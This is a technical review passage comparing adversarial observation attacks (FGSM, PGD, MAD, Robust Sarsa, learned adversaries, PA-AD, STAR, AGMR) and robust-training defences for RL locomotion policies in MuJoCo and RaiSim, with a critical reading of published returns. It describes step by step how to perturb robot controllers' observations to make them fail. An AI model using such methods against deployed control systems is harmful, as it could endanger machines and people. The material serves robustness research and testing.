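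The black-box attacks provide a check on the white-box result. In the substitute-network attack, the attacker trains another policy on the same task, computes the FGSM perturbation on that policy and applies it to the victim. At a perturbation strength of 0.005, HalfCheetah's return was 2,149.7 under this attack, compared with 3,447.6 under white-box FGSM. An attacker who knows less should not normally do better, so the white-box gradient may have pointed in a poor direction at this strength.

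The query-based results are similarly doubtful. HalfCheetah's return was 6,173.8 under the query-based attack at 0.005, nearly twice its return under white-box FGSM. The query-based attack nudges each observation entry up and down and records how the loss changes. With the same loss, this should give almost the same signs as backpropagation, and so almost the same perturbation.

Different losses could explain the gap. The query-based attack's loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the action that the critic rates lowest. For white-box FGSM, Xiao and colleagues refer to Huang and colleagues' method, which needs action probabilities that a DDPG policy does not have, so it is unclear which loss they used. Large variation in returns between runs could also explain the gap, but the table has no spreads or episode counts to check this.

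At a strength of 0.01, the losses from the four attacks are much closer together, ranging from 82% to 88% in HalfCheetah. The evidence for a large loss at this strength is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact return at 0.005.

#### How many steps the returns cover

The number of steps the returns cover is also somewhat uncertain. The published paper describes them as rewards from the first 500 frames, but in the 2019 version by Xiao and colleagues, the same clean returns, 8,257 and 3,061, are for full episodes of 1,000 steps. The two MuJoCo scores stayed the same between versions, while the clean scores for the other tasks changed, as one would expect from a shorter count. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the score fell from 21 to 6.

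The implied speeds also suggest that episodes ran for the full 1,000 steps. To earn a return of 8,257 in 500 steps, HalfCheetah would have to average at least 16.5 metres per second, compared with at least 8.3 over 1,000 steps. Hopper would need to average about 5.1 metres per second instead of 2.1.

If the clean and attacked returns cover different numbers of steps, that difference alone could look like a loss. For example, if the clean Hopper return covered 1,000 steps but the attacked returns covered only 500, a robot unaffected by the attack would score about 1,531. All eight attacked Hopper returns are higher than that, so in that case the attacks might have done no damage.

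One HalfCheetah result makes such a mismatch unlikely. Under the fixed perturbation at 0.005, HalfCheetah scored 8,263.6, almost exactly its clean return. It could hardly score that much in 500 steps, so at least this attacked return probably covers a full episode. The Hopper returns in the same table probably cover full episodes too, but Hopper's 44% loss is still less certain than HalfCheetah's 88% loss.

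The Hopper returns are also odd because doubling epsilon hardly changed them. They all lie between 1,687 and 1,844, whichever attack was used. A return of 1,703 could come from a Hopper that kept its usual pace and fell after about 556 steps, or from one that stayed upright for the whole episode and moved at about 0.7 metres per second. The second explanation fits the steady returns somewhat better, because a robot that has settled into a slow, stable hop might tolerate a further small increase in epsilon. Episode lengths would show which explanation is right.

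The perturbation of 0.01 that reduced HalfCheetah's return by 88% is not necessarily a smaller physical error than the 0.15 used in robust-training papers, because it is unclear how the 0-to-1 scale applies to a robot's velocities.

### An undefended SAC policy in HalfCheetah

A SAC policy in HalfCheetah also lost return under attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes the policy, which has three hidden layers of 256 units and was trained for 20 million steps in version 5 of the task. The paper's main attack is FGM_QAC, which follows the critic's gradient through the policy and limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

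Before using the attack in training, the team tested it on this undefended policy, which they kept fixed. They varied the perturbation length from step to step, up to a maximum of 0.3. They also changed how much of the return to preserve, as a fraction of the gap between the clean return and the return under the strongest permitted attack. When they lowered this fraction, the average perturbation became longer and the return fell. When they raised it towards 1, the return went back to its clean level. The paper plots these results as curves, which show the direction of the effect but don't give a percentage loss to compare with the others.

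The perturbations were small, since a length of 0.3 spread evenly over 17 entries changes each entry by about 0.07. The team used Stable-Baselines3 and lists no observation normalisation, so the perturbations are probably in raw observation units. In the PPO study, an epsilon of 2.0 corresponds to a length of 8.2, about 27 times as long. The SAC policy lost some return to perturbations far smaller than those that left the PPO policy with about 60% of its return. The critic-based loss may explain part of this difference, and differences between the policies may explain the rest.

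### Why HalfCheetah kept more of its return in the PPO study

ul Abdeen and Jin suggest that HalfCheetah's network contains robust or "antifragile" components, meaning parameters that help it under stress. The tasks also differ in their rules and rewards, and the policies may differ in how they run. None of these explanations can be a general reason why HalfCheetah resists attack, because DDPG policies lost 88% in the same task. A stronger attack also took 41% of the undiscounted return from HalfCheetah policies that Chen and colleagues had trained to be robust.

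#### Termination and recovery

HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so a policy can still earn reward after a mistake. Suppose a policy that earns 2,500 without an attack is attacked, tips over at step 200, recovers, and averages 1.5 points per step over the full 1,000 steps. It earns 1,500, a 40% loss. If the episode had ended when the robot tipped over, the policy would have earned only about 300, an 88% loss.

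A tester can measure the effect of termination from recorded episodes, without running new attacks. For each attacked and clean HalfCheetah episode, the tester finds the step where the torso angle first left a chosen range and recomputes the return up to that step. If HalfCheetah's percentage loss then rises to the level of Hopper's, termination accounts for most of the difference between the two.

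Turning off termination in Hopper is a less useful test. Gymnasium then gives the bonus only while the robot is within its healthy range, so a Hopper lying on the floor receives almost no reward. Its return hardly changes unless it can get up and hop again. HalfCheetah's advantage therefore depends on its ability to recover as well as on the lack of a termination rule.

Termination also limits which states a policy sees in training. With a raw error of 0.5 radians, a Hopper policy observes a lean that it has never encountered, but a HalfCheetah policy may have trained in many awkward postures, including those that follow a fall.

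Repeating the PPO tests at equal normalised strengths would reduce this difference. If HalfCheetah's torso angle varied widely in training, that entry has a large standard deviation, so the same normalised epsilon causes a larger physical error. If HalfCheetah still lost less, its wider range of training postures would be a less likely explanation. Nakanishi and colleagues list common attack strengths of 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2D. The higher value for HalfCheetah may mean that it is sturdier, but this is weak evidence because researchers could have chosen the values for other reasons.

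#### The reward formula

HalfCheetah receives no bonus for staying upright, so it should lose a larger percentage of its reward than Hopper as long as neither robot falls. Ignoring torque penalties, if an attack slows both robots from 2.5 to 1.25 metres per second, HalfCheetah loses 50% of its reward per step. Hopper loses 36%, from 3.5 to 2.25, because it still receives its bonus of 1 per step.

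In HalfCheetah, an attack that makes the policy apply weaker torques could reduce the torque penalty by up to 0.6 points per step, or 600 per episode. This would offset some of the reward lost to slower running. Gymnasium reports the forward reward and torque penalty separately at each step, so a tester can distinguish the two effects by logging both.

The time between actions does not explain the result either. HalfCheetah applies each set of torques for 0.05 seconds, about six times as long as Hopper or Walker2D, so a bad action has longer to do harm. Errors that change sign from one action to the next are also less likely to cancel out before they move the body.

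#### The gait

A fast gait probably requires more precise timing than a slow one. The PPO policy's clean return of 2,500 corresponds to a speed of about 2.5 to 3.1 metres per second, while the DDPG policy ran at more than 8 metres per second. Under attack, the DDPG policy's return fell to 980, below the PPO policy's 1,500, so its higher clean return alone does not explain its larger loss.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of gait, because the two experiments also used different algorithms, networks, loss functions and units. A better test would save copies of one policy at several stages of training, for example when its clean return reaches 2,500, 5,000 and 8,000, and attack each copy with the same method and raw epsilon. If the percentage loss in return rose with the clean return, the small loss in the PPO study would probably reflect a slow, undemanding gait. Videos of the attacked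 runs would also help, since two policies with the same return can move differently.

#### Parameters that withstand stress

ul Abdeen and Jin looked for antifragile parameters by setting some of a network's weights to zero and measuring the change in return. A low-pass filter removes weights above a threshold, a high-pass filter removes those below it, and a pulse-wave filter removes those in a narrow band. They classify weights as antifragile if the return rises after their removal.

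The results fit their explanation badly. With the low-pass filter, they found antifragile weights over wide ranges of thresholds in Hopper and Walker2D, the two robots whose returns fell most. In HalfCheetah, such weights appeared only at thresholds from 1.11 to 1.32 and epsilons up to 2.38, and they describe its resilience in this test as lower. Under FGSM at an epsilon of 2.0, the pulse-wave filter reduced HalfCheetah's return at most thresholds.

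The definition has another problem. If removing certain weights raises the return under attack, those weights were making the intact network worse, so having many of them would help explain why a policy collapses rather than why it survives.

Under attack, the score is the filtered network's return minus the intact network's return, so it also depends on how much the intact network still earns. In Hopper, the intact network earns almost nothing, so the score can hardly be negative, while in HalfCheetah the intact network earns 1,500, so filtering can lower the return much further. This difference could make Hopper's weights look more antifragile than HalfCheetah's even if the networks were equally sensitive. It can't explain all of the results, because the low-pass filter also raised returns in Hopper and Walker2D without an attack.

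Measuring the torques would test the explanation more directly. At each step, the tester computes the policy's torques for the true and perturbed observations, clips both to the permitted range, and records the difference. If the attack changes HalfCheetah's clipped torques much less than Hopper's at the same normalised epsilon, the protection comes from HalfCheetah's policy network. If the torques change as much as Hopper's and HalfCheetah keeps running, the protection comes from its body and the rules of the task.

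The lack of termination, combined with the ability to recover, is the most plausible explanation on current evidence. It follows from the rules of the task and fits a robot that slows down but keeps running. A slow gait may well have contributed. Stress-resistant parameters are the least supported explanation, since the filter results suggest the opposite.

### Returns grouped by the units of epsilon

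The table below groups the FGSM results by unit, since epsilons in different groups are not comparable.

| Units of epsilon | Source | Robot and policy | What the attack changes | Epsilon | Episodes | Return without attack | Return under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per entry, probably raw | ul Abdeen and Jin | Hopper, PPO | log-probability of the action | 0.5 and above | not stated | not stated | near 0 | nearly all |
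| Per entry, probably raw | ul Abdeen and Jin | Walker2D, PPO | log-probability of the action | 1.0 and above | not stated | about 2,000 | about 500, or near 0 | 75% or more |
| Per entry, probably raw | ul Abdeen and Jin | HalfCheetah, PPO | log-probability of the action | 2.0 | not stated | about 2,500 | about 1,500, possibly less | 40% or more |
| Per entry, probably normalised | *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* | Walker2D, PPO | $V$ at the false observation | 0 to 0.2 | 50 | about 4,600 | plotted; attack effective only from 0.2 | not stated |
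| Per entry, on a 0-to-1 scale | Xiao and colleagues | Hopper, DDPG | unclear | 0.005 | not stated | 3,061.4 | 1,703.0 | 44% |
| Per entry, on a 0-to-1 scale | Xiao and colleagues | Hopper, DDPG | unclear | 0.01 | not stated | 3,061.4 | 1,687.2 | 45% |
| Per entry, on a 0-to-1 scale | Xiao and colleagues | HalfCheetah, DDPG | unclear | 0.005 | not stated | 8,257.1 | 3,447.6 | 58% |
| Per entry, on a 0-to-1 scale | Xiao and colleagues | HalfCheetah, DDPG | unclear | 0.01 | not stated | 8,257.1 | 980.1 | 88% |
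| Euclidean length, probably raw | *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* | HalfCheetah, SAC | $Q$ in the true state | up to 0.3 | 20 per checkpoint | plotted | plotted; falls as the length grows | not stated |

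## Checking FGSM against stronger attacks

A policy's return under FGSM is an upper bound on its worst-case return, which is its return against the strongest adversary within epsilon. If a Walker2D policy earns 3,400 under FGSM, its worst-case return is at most about 3,400 but could be 300. A low return under FGSM therefore shows that a policy is fragile, but a high return is only weak evidence that it is robust. Each additional attack gives another upper bound, and the lowest bound is the most informative.

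FGSM can miss the most harmful observation because it computes the gradient at a single point, because its loss poorly predicts the return, or because it plans only one time step ahead. Iterated FGSM and PGD recompute the gradient at each step of the attack. The MAD attack and Robust Sarsa also take repeated steps, but with a different loss. The learned adversary and PA-AD can also plan ahead, because they learn from the rewards of whole episodes.

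### Iterated FGSM and PGD

Iterated FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method, replaces FGSM's single step with $K$ smaller ones.

1. Start at the true observation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current false observation.
3. Move every entry by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its derivative's sign.
4. If an entry is now more than epsilon from its true value, clip it back to the limit.
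5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ steps are complete, then pass the result to the policy.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but usually starts from a random point near the true observation.

For the linear policy $a = 2s_1 - 0.5s_2$, the gradient is the same everywhere, so iterated FGSM shifts the torque by 0.25, as FGSM does. Iteration helps only if the signs of the gradient change between steps. Suppose epsilon is 0.075 and the loss peaks when one entry is 0.04 above its true value. FGSM raises the entry by the full 0.075 and overshoots the peak. Ten steps of 0.0075 bring the entry up to the peak and then back and forth across it, and the entry ends 0.045 above its true value.

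The step size is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe $\alpha = \epsilon/K$ as typical, and Mohan and colleagues use ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ by default. With this step size and no random start, an entry reaches its limit only if all $K$ steps have the same sign. If eight of ten steps push it up and two push it down, it ends at 60% of $\epsilon$. With ten steps of $\epsilon/4$, an entry could reach the limit even if some of the signs differed.

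### The MAD attack

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that maximises

$$(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)).$$

At each step, the attack computes the gradient, adds random noise, takes the sign of the sum, moves the observation and clips it. The noise is needed because the gradient is zero at the true observation. For a DDPG policy, the attacker replaces $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix.

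The MAD attack needs only the policy network, so a poor critic cannot weaken it, but a large change in the torques may be harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, the attack cut the Hopper policy's return by 52%, to 1,505.2. It cut the Walker2D policy's return by only 3%, to 4,469.1, about as much as random noise did. Robust Sarsa cut the same Walker2D policy's return to 913.7, so the permitted range contained very harmful observations that the MAD attack missed.

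### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa uses the separately trained $Q$ critic described earlier, whose loss includes a penalty for sharp changes in $Q$ around each recorded action.

1. Train the critic on recorded episodes, slowly widening the range of actions that the penalty covers.
2. At each step of a test episode, take several gradient steps on the observation to lower $Q(s, \mu(\hat{s}))$.
3. Repeat with other training settings and report the lowest return.

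The penalty made the attack much stronger in Hopper and Walker2D but weaker in Humanoid. In Hopper, the attack reduced the policy's return to 779.4 with the penalty and 2,757.0 without it. In Walker2D, the returns were 913.7 with the penalty and 2,224.7 without it. In Humanoid, they were 1,036.0 with the penalty and 716.4 without it.

The table for the Hopper comparison gives epsilon as 0.05, while the paper's main table gives 0.075 for the same Robust Sarsa return. The 0.05 is probably a misprint, but if the attack without the penalty did run at 0.05, the smaller epsilon would explain part of the gap.

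### The learned adversary

Robust Sarsa's critic, like any ordinary $Q$ critic, does not account for later perturbations. Suppose one perturbation reduces Hopper's future return by 5 points if the attack then stops. Another reduces it by only 1 point, but leaves the robot leaning so far that a second perturbation would make it fall and lose 500 points. An attack that follows this critic chooses the first perturbation at every step and may never make the robot fall.

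The strongest adversary takes its own later perturbations into account. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the value $\tilde{V}$ of a fixed policy under this adversary satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and $R$ the reward. In a small task with finitely many states, one can start from any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. A robot's positions and velocities are continuous, so this calculation is not feasible for locomotion.

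In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) approximate the strongest adversary with a second network. Because the policy under attack is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, and finding the best perturbations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

1. The adversary network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, one number per observation entry.
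2. The software clips the perturbed observation to the permitted range.
3. The policy acts on the clipped observation, and the simulator returns a reward $r$.
4. The adversary receives $-r$.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary, and the process repeats.

The team puts "optimal" in quotation marks in this attack's name because a trained network only approximates the strongest adversary. The attack doesn't need the policy's gradients, but its adversary must train against the policy for many episodes. For each policy, the team trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the most harmful one. FGSM needs no training, except for any critic that its loss requires.

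A small example in the same paper shows that the weakness does not have to come from a neural network. An agent on a grid uses a lookup table to reach a target while avoiding traps. An adversary that can shift the agent's observed position by one cell makes it walk into a trap repeatedly.

### PA-AD

A learned adversary for Hopper has to choose 11 numbers at each step, although the policy turns them into only three torques. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2021) takes advantage of this difference with an attack called Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), which splits the adversary into two parts. The "director", a network trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a direction in which to change the policy's output. The "actor", which is not trained, uses the policy's weights to search for the permitted observation that moves the output furthest in that direction.

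If $d$ is the director's proposed direction for the torques and $M$ is the matrix of derivatives of the policy's mean action, a one-step version of the actor would be

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(M^\top d).$$

This is an FGSM step in which a trained network, the director, chooses the direction. For the linear policy with one torque, the director only has to learn when to push the torque up or down.

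Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack pushes the policy as far as the permitted range allows in some direction. If the director finds the right direction, the actor can therefore achieve the strongest attack by pushing as far as possible. A gradient-based actor may not reach the furthest point, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

The split reduces the adversary's output from 11 numbers to three for Hopper and from 17 to six for the other two robots. The reduction is far larger for image policies, which can have tens of thousands of inputs and fewer than 20 actions. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD reduced returns more than earlier attacks in both Atari and MuJoCo tasks, but its main advantage over a directly learned adversary probably comes in tasks with images.

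### The 2021 comparison on undefended PPO policies

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on undefended PPO policies, with 50 episodes per test. They trained 21 policies for each robot and reported the one with median robustness, which guards against choosing an unusually fragile policy. The table shows the mean return, with the percentage loss in brackets.

| Attack | Hopper, epsilon 0.075 | Walker2D, epsilon 0.05 | HalfCheetah, epsilon 0.15 |
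|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 (34%) | 3,007 (33%) | 5,486 (23%) |
| Critic attack | 1,464 (54%) | 3,424 (23%) | 5,761 (19%) |
| MAD on an imitator network | 2,234 (29%) | 2,786 (38%) | 1,637 (77%) |
| MAD | 1,410 (55%) | 2,869 (36%) | 1,836 (74%) |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 (75%) | 1,336 (70%) | 489 (93%) |
| Learned adversary | 636 (80%) | 1,086 (76%) | −660 (109%) |

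The comparison does not include FGSM. The most similar attack it includes is the critic attack, which for PPO probably uses several gradient steps to lower $V$ at the false observation, as it did in the team's 2020 paper.

Testing with only the critic attack would make both policies look more robust than they are. The Walker2D policy keeps 77% of its return under the critic attack but only 24% under the learned adversary. The HalfCheetah policy keeps 81% under the critic attack, but its return is negative under the learned adversary.

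In Walker2D and HalfCheetah, the critic attack also reduced returns less than random noise did. Judging by the spread across episodes, these gaps are only about 1.7 and 1.4 times their standard errors, so noise may not be the stronger attack. Still, following the gradient of $V$, which doesn't account for the policy's response, had no visible benefit over noise on these two policies.

The team recorded 100 episodes, trained an imitator network to copy the policy's actions, and computed the MAD perturbation on the imitator. In Walker2D and HalfCheetah, this did about as much damage as computing MAD with the policy's real weights, so keeping the weights secret would not have protected these two policies.

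HalfCheetah shows most clearly that planning ahead can strengthen an attack. Under Robust Sarsa, the return is a small positive number, and the team describes the robot as failing and coming to a stop. The learned adversary makes the robot run backwards, with a return of −660, which is below the −600 that torque penalties alone can produce.

These results also count against the idea that HalfCheetah is naturally resistant, which ul Abdeen and Jin's measurements seemed to suggest. Its 109% drop in return does not show that it is the most fragile robot either, because its epsilon was two to three times the other robots' and its return can fall below zero.

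#### How far to trust the ranking

The two strongest attacks got more attempts than the others. Robust Sarsa's reported return is the lowest from 30 critics, and the learned adversary's is the lowest from 100 to 200 networks. Picking the lowest of many noisy averages makes an attack look stronger than it is. If 150 adversaries were equally harmful in Walker2D, the lowest average would fall roughly 190 points below the true one by chance. This bias is far too small to explain the gap to the MAD attack, but it makes the order of Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary in Walker2D less certain. Running the selected adversary on new episodes would remove the bias.

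In Hopper, the robot's return under the learned adversary is 636 points, with a spread of only 9 points between episodes, so the robot apparently fails in the same way every time. At its usual reward per step, it would earn 636 points in about 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds.

The random-noise row is harder to explain. The Hopper policy is probably the same one as in the 2020 paper, because its unattacked return and spread are the same. Yet noise at the same epsilon reduced its return to 2,915 in the 2020 paper and to 2,101 in the 2021 paper, a difference of more than five times its standard error. The two papers may have generated the noise differently. The gradient attacks look much stronger relative to noise when the 2020 figure is the control, so a noise control needs to be described as precisely as the attack.

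### When FGSM does more damage than PGD

PGD searches a range that includes FGSM's observation, so with a good step size and enough steps, it should usually find an observation with at least as high a loss. But ul Abdeen and Jin found that FGSM reduced the returns of their PPO policies more than iterated FGSM and PGD did.

Mohan and colleagues found the same for the DQN agent in LunarLander. Its area-under-the-curve score was 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, a difference of about 15 points in return if its clean return was close to its training best. In Highway, the DQN agent scored 0.969 under FGSM and 0.989 under PGD. But the SAC agent in LunarLander scored 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD, so PGD did far more damage to that agent.

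#### Steps that cancel out

Ul Abdeen and Jin's explanation is that FGSM uses all of epsilon in a single step, while the iterative attacks produce smaller total shifts, partly because of "re-sampling and repeated clipping". They do not state the step size or the number of steps.

Clipping to the epsilon limit is an unlikely cause. It leaves a clipped observation entry exactly epsilon from its true value, as FGSM does. Clipping could matter if the code also forced observations into a fixed range, as image attacks do to keep pixels valid.

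Steps of $\epsilon/K$ are a more plausible cause, because every disagreement between signs shortens the total shift. A random start shortens it further. If each entry starts at a uniformly random point in its permitted range, the average entry ends at 75% of $\epsilon$ even when all the signs agree, because an entry that starts on the wrong side uses some of its steps to return to its original value.

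Re-sampling could weaken the attack even more, because the gradient of the log-probability loss depends on the random draw behind the chosen action. If the code draws a new action at the current false observation before each small step, the gradient's signs are close to random. Ten random steps of $\epsilon/10$ typically move an entry of the observation by 32% of $\epsilon$, and 40 steps of $\epsilon/40$ move it by 16%, so adding steps would weaken the attack. It is unclear whether "re-sampling" refers to the action or to the random start.

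The large epsilons in this experiment make the signs more likely to disagree, since a network's gradient can change more over a distance of 2 than over 0.05. In RoAd-RL, where epsilon never exceeds 0.05, the signs probably agree more often, which fits the small gap for DQN.

#### Too few steps

If an iterative attack takes $K$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$ with no random start, too few steps cannot explain why it lowers returns less than FGSM, because with $K = 1$ it is FGSM. Too few steps can explain the result if the step size is fixed. A step of 0.01 would suit pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, but 40 such steps change an observation entry by at most 0.4, which is a fifth of the change allowed when $\epsilon$ is 2.0.

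A fixed step size would also make returns level off, because raising epsilon beyond $K\alpha$ would no longer strengthen the attack. If Walker2D's plateau at a return of about 500 was measured under the iterative attacks, a fixed step size could have caused it. The robot could also have reached a point where larger observation errors made little difference.

#### Evidence from four-legged robots

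PGD can be stronger than FGSM even with small steps. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked PPO policies for two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, in the physics simulator RaiSim rather than MuJoCo. PGD beat FGSM on both robots with steps of $\epsilon/10$ or $\epsilon/20$. The table gives the average reward per step over 20 episodes.

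| Attack | Aliengo, epsilon 0.025 | ANYmal, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 1.141 |
| Random noise | 0.927 | 1.128 |
| FGSM | 0.819 | 0.947 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.734 | 0.805 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.701 | 0.804 |

Doubling the number of steps made no difference for ANYmal, and the change for Aliengo is within what chance could produce.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same group, tested ANYmal on three terrains at an epsilon of 0.125. PGD left a lower reward than FGSM on flat ground (0.831 against 0.932) and among obstacles (0.744 against 0.820). On hills, FGSM left a slightly lower reward than PGD (0.811 against 0.827), but this gap is much smaller than the spread over ten episodes.

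PGD's advantage in these tests may come from its random start as well as from its repeated steps. According to both papers, the loss is typically a squared error or a cross-entropy. If it was the squared distance from the policy's original action, FGSM's gradient would have vanished or pointed in a random direction, while PGD starts from a different point, where it can find a useful gradient. A weak gradient at the true observation could also explain why FGSM barely affected the SAC agent in LunarLander. Testing a single FGSM step from a random start would separate the effect of the random start from that of the repeated steps.

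#### A loss that does not track the return

PGD may also raise the loss more than FGSM and still do less damage, if the loss is a poor guide to the return. In the example with the peak at 0.04, PGD ends with a higher loss but a smaller error in the observation. If the robot falls because of the size of the error, FGSM does more harm because it overshoots the peak.

A similar effect is possible for the DQN agent in LunarLander. Once an attack makes the agent switch actions, raising the loss further may change nothing, and the damage depends on which action the agent switches to. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step is enough to move the observation across the agent's decision boundaries. This would explain why FGSM works well, but not why PGD works less well than FGSM.

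The steps used against ul Abdeen and Jin's policies most likely cancelled out or were too small, because this matches the pair's own account of smaller total shifts. A poor loss function may also have contributed.

#### Checks that would settle it

The tester can distinguish these explanations by recording each attack's final loss and perturbation size at the same true observations.

| Result | Likely cause |
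|---|---|
| PGD with one step of epsilon and no random start differs from FGSM | a coding error, or a different random action in the loss |
| PGD ends with a lower loss than FGSM, and its average shift is well below epsilon | steps that are too small or cancel out |
| PGD's loss keeps rising when the tester adds steps of the same size | too few steps |
| PGD ends with a higher loss than FGSM, but the policy's return is also higher | a loss that is a poor guide to the return |
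| The gap disappears in a new set of episodes | sampling error |

The chosen action must stay fixed during all the small steps. The tester can then try larger steps, such as $\epsilon/4$, and keep the observation with the highest loss. If FGSM's own observation is among the candidates, this version of PGD cannot end with a lower loss than FGSM. If it still reduces returns less than FGSM does, the loss is a poor measure of damage, and a Robust Sarsa critic is a good replacement.

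A further test isolates the effect of perturbation size by keeping the sign of each entry in PGD's final perturbation and enlarging every entry to the full epsilon. If the return then drops to FGSM's level, PGD was weaker because its perturbations were smaller.

### Attacks that choose which entries to change

Both 2025 papers on four-legged robots also introduce attacks that change some observation entries more than others. The first, called STAR, trains a network to sort the entries into critical and less important ones at each time step. The perturbation is

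$$\eta = \epsilon\,\big[\beta m + (1-\beta)(1-m)\big]\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J),$$

where the multiplication is entry by entry, $m$ is 1 for critical entries and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.8, critical entries move by 0.08 and the others by 0.02. The attack computes its gradient at a slightly noisy copy of the state so that it does not vanish.

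STAR reduced Aliengo's reward per step to 0.622 and ANYmal's to 0.714, losses of 34% and 37%. FGSM caused losses of 13% and 17%. (The STAR paper gives 45% for ANYmal, but that is ANYmal's loss divided by Aliengo's unattacked reward.) The network concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs in a pattern that repeated over time, possibly in step with the gait.

Surprisingly, smaller changes do more harm. For the linear policy, the mask in this example would reduce the torque shift from 0.25 to 0.17. Because the limit applies to each entry separately, a smaller change to one entry also does not allow a larger change to another. STAR's advantage must therefore come from the policy's non-linearity or from errors in the loss. The network learns from the robot's reward, so it can reduce the changes to entries that the gradient pushes in an unhelpful direction. With a better loss, such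 as one based on an accurate $Q$ critic, the mask might help less.

The companion paper's attack, AGMR, sets $\beta$ automatically from the gradients,

$$\beta = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{g}_c}{\bar{g}_c + \bar{g}_r}\right),$$

where $\bar{g}_c$ and $\bar{g}_r$ are the average gradient sizes for the critical and remaining entries and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The AGMR paper states that $\beta$ approaches 1 when the critical entries dominate. But the fraction lies between 0 and 1, so $\beta$ can only range from 0.5 to 0.73, and critical entries move at most 2.7 times as far as the others.

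On flat ground, AGMR reduced ANYmal's reward to 0.623 and made the robot fall in four of ten episodes, while under FGSM the reward was 0.932 and the robot never fell. The best competing attack, a version of iterated FGSM that randomly transforms its inputs, reduced the reward to 0.777 and also caused four falls. Given spreads of 0.328 and 0.197 over ten episodes, AGMR's lead over that attack could be due to chance, though its lead over FGSM is less likely to be.

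## Testing policies trained to resist perturbed observations

Several training methods help a policy keep its return under attack. Testing the resulting policies is harder than testing undefended ones, because a defence may work against weak attacks such as FGSM and still fail against strong ones.

### Training on gradient-perturbed observations

In 2017, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, trained policies on gradient perturbations in Hopper, HalfCheetah, a walker and an inverted pendulum. At each time step, with probability $\varphi$, their method adds

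$$\delta = \epsilon\,\nabla_s \lVert \mu(s) \rVert^2,$$

which pushes the policy towards larger torques. They used the gradient itself instead of its sign because a fixed step suits pixels better than observation entries with different physical units. To help training converge, they started without perturbations and raised $\varphi$ every 200 iterations.

Mandlekar and colleagues left out their results for observation attacks for lack of space. Their reported experiments perturb the robot's true state or physical properties such as mass and friction. They trained 15 agents of each type and reported the one with the best learning curve, so a typical agent probably did worse.

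In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies against a gradient attack on the critic and then ran their full set of attacks. The lowest return was below ordinary PPO's in Hopper (291 versus 636) and Walker2D (733 versus 1,086), but above it in HalfCheetah (447 versus −660). One likely reason for the poor results is that the policy learns to handle only the false observations that the training attack produces. The box of permitted observations has 2,048 corners for Hopper and 131,072 for each of the other robots, so a stronger attack can use many observations that the training attack did not produce.

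### Penalising changes in action

SA-PPO, which the same team introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the ordinary PPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)\Big].$$

$D$ measures how far apart two action distributions are, and $\kappa$ is the penalty's weight. Training can approximate the maximum with a noisy gradient search, which may miss the worst observation. It can also use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over the whole box but usually overestimates the change.

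If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the policy is a Gaussian with fixed covariance, the penalty is half the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. Testing an SA-PPO policy with the MAD attack therefore largely repeats the policy's training.

The linear policy $a = 2s_1 - 0.5s_2$ shows why the penalty can reduce the clean return. With an epsilon of 0.1, the torque can shift by 0.25, which gives a penalty of 0.125 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Halving both weights cuts the penalty to about 0.03, but it also halves the policy's response when the robot really leans. In Hopper, Zhang and colleagues found that a $\kappa$ of 1.0 reduced the clean return to 1,436, not far above the roughly 1,000 that a robot earns by standing still.

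Like the MAD attack, the penalty treats a shift in torque the same whether it is harmless or makes the robot fall.

### Alternating with a learned adversary

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) exposes the policy to attacks that plan ahead.

1. Freeze the adversary, run the policy on perturbed observations and update the policy with PPO.
2. Freeze the policy, run more episodes and update the adversary.
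3. Repeat until training ends.

The adversary needs its own episodes, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation.

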